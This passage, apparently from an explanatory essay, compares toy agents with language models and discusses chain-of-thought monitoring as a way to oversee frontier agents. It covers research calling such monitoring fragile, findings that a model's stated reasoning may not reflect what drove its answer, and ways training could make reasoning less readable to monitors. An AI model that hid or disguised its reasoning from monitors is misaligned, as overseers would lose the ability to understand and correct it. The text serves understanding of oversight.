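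Researchers had anticipated this. Gizmodo notes that in mid-2025 several people at OpenAI, including its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, helped write a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". They were reasoning about language models and how companies train them. Toy environments could have contributed little to that forecast, because toy agents have no chain of thought.

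### Watching a toy agent and reading a language model

Researchers can record everything a toy agent does and run it again from the same random seed to get the same behavior. For the agent that chooses among 4 moves at each of 10 steps, they could examine all of the roughly one million possible sequences. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 100 words, so nobody can examine more than a tiny fraction of them.

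A toy agent gives no reasons, but its world is usually simple enough that an observer can work out why it acts as it does. Krcah could see just by looking at his creatures that they were poles kicking their feet into the air. This is possible because the environment is small, and an observer could not do it if the same agent acted in a large one. A frontier agent that works for hours in real software leaves a record too long and complicated to interpret from its actions alone, so its written reasoning matters much more to an observer than a toy agent's would.

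How far people can trust that reasoning depends on how the model was trained. A model that has mainly imitated human text writes reasons that are easy to read, but Turpin and colleagues showed that these may not be what determined its answer. RL on final results may make the reasoning more trustworthy at first, because a model that solves hard problems by reasoning in words has to do some of the work in those words. That would explain why the reasoning of the models in the 2025 study so often revealed what they were doing. This benefit is most likely to be lost when training also rewards a model for how its reasoning looks to a monitor, or when the model's design lets it do more of the work without words.

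Human concepts are better at predicting what models can do than how they will behave. The measured demands of a task predict a model's performance fairly well, even on new benchmarks. The argument from human training data has had no comparable success in predicting behavior so far. Forecasters can extrapolate from a model they have already tested, but a new round of training can produce behavior that neither specialists nor frontier models predict.
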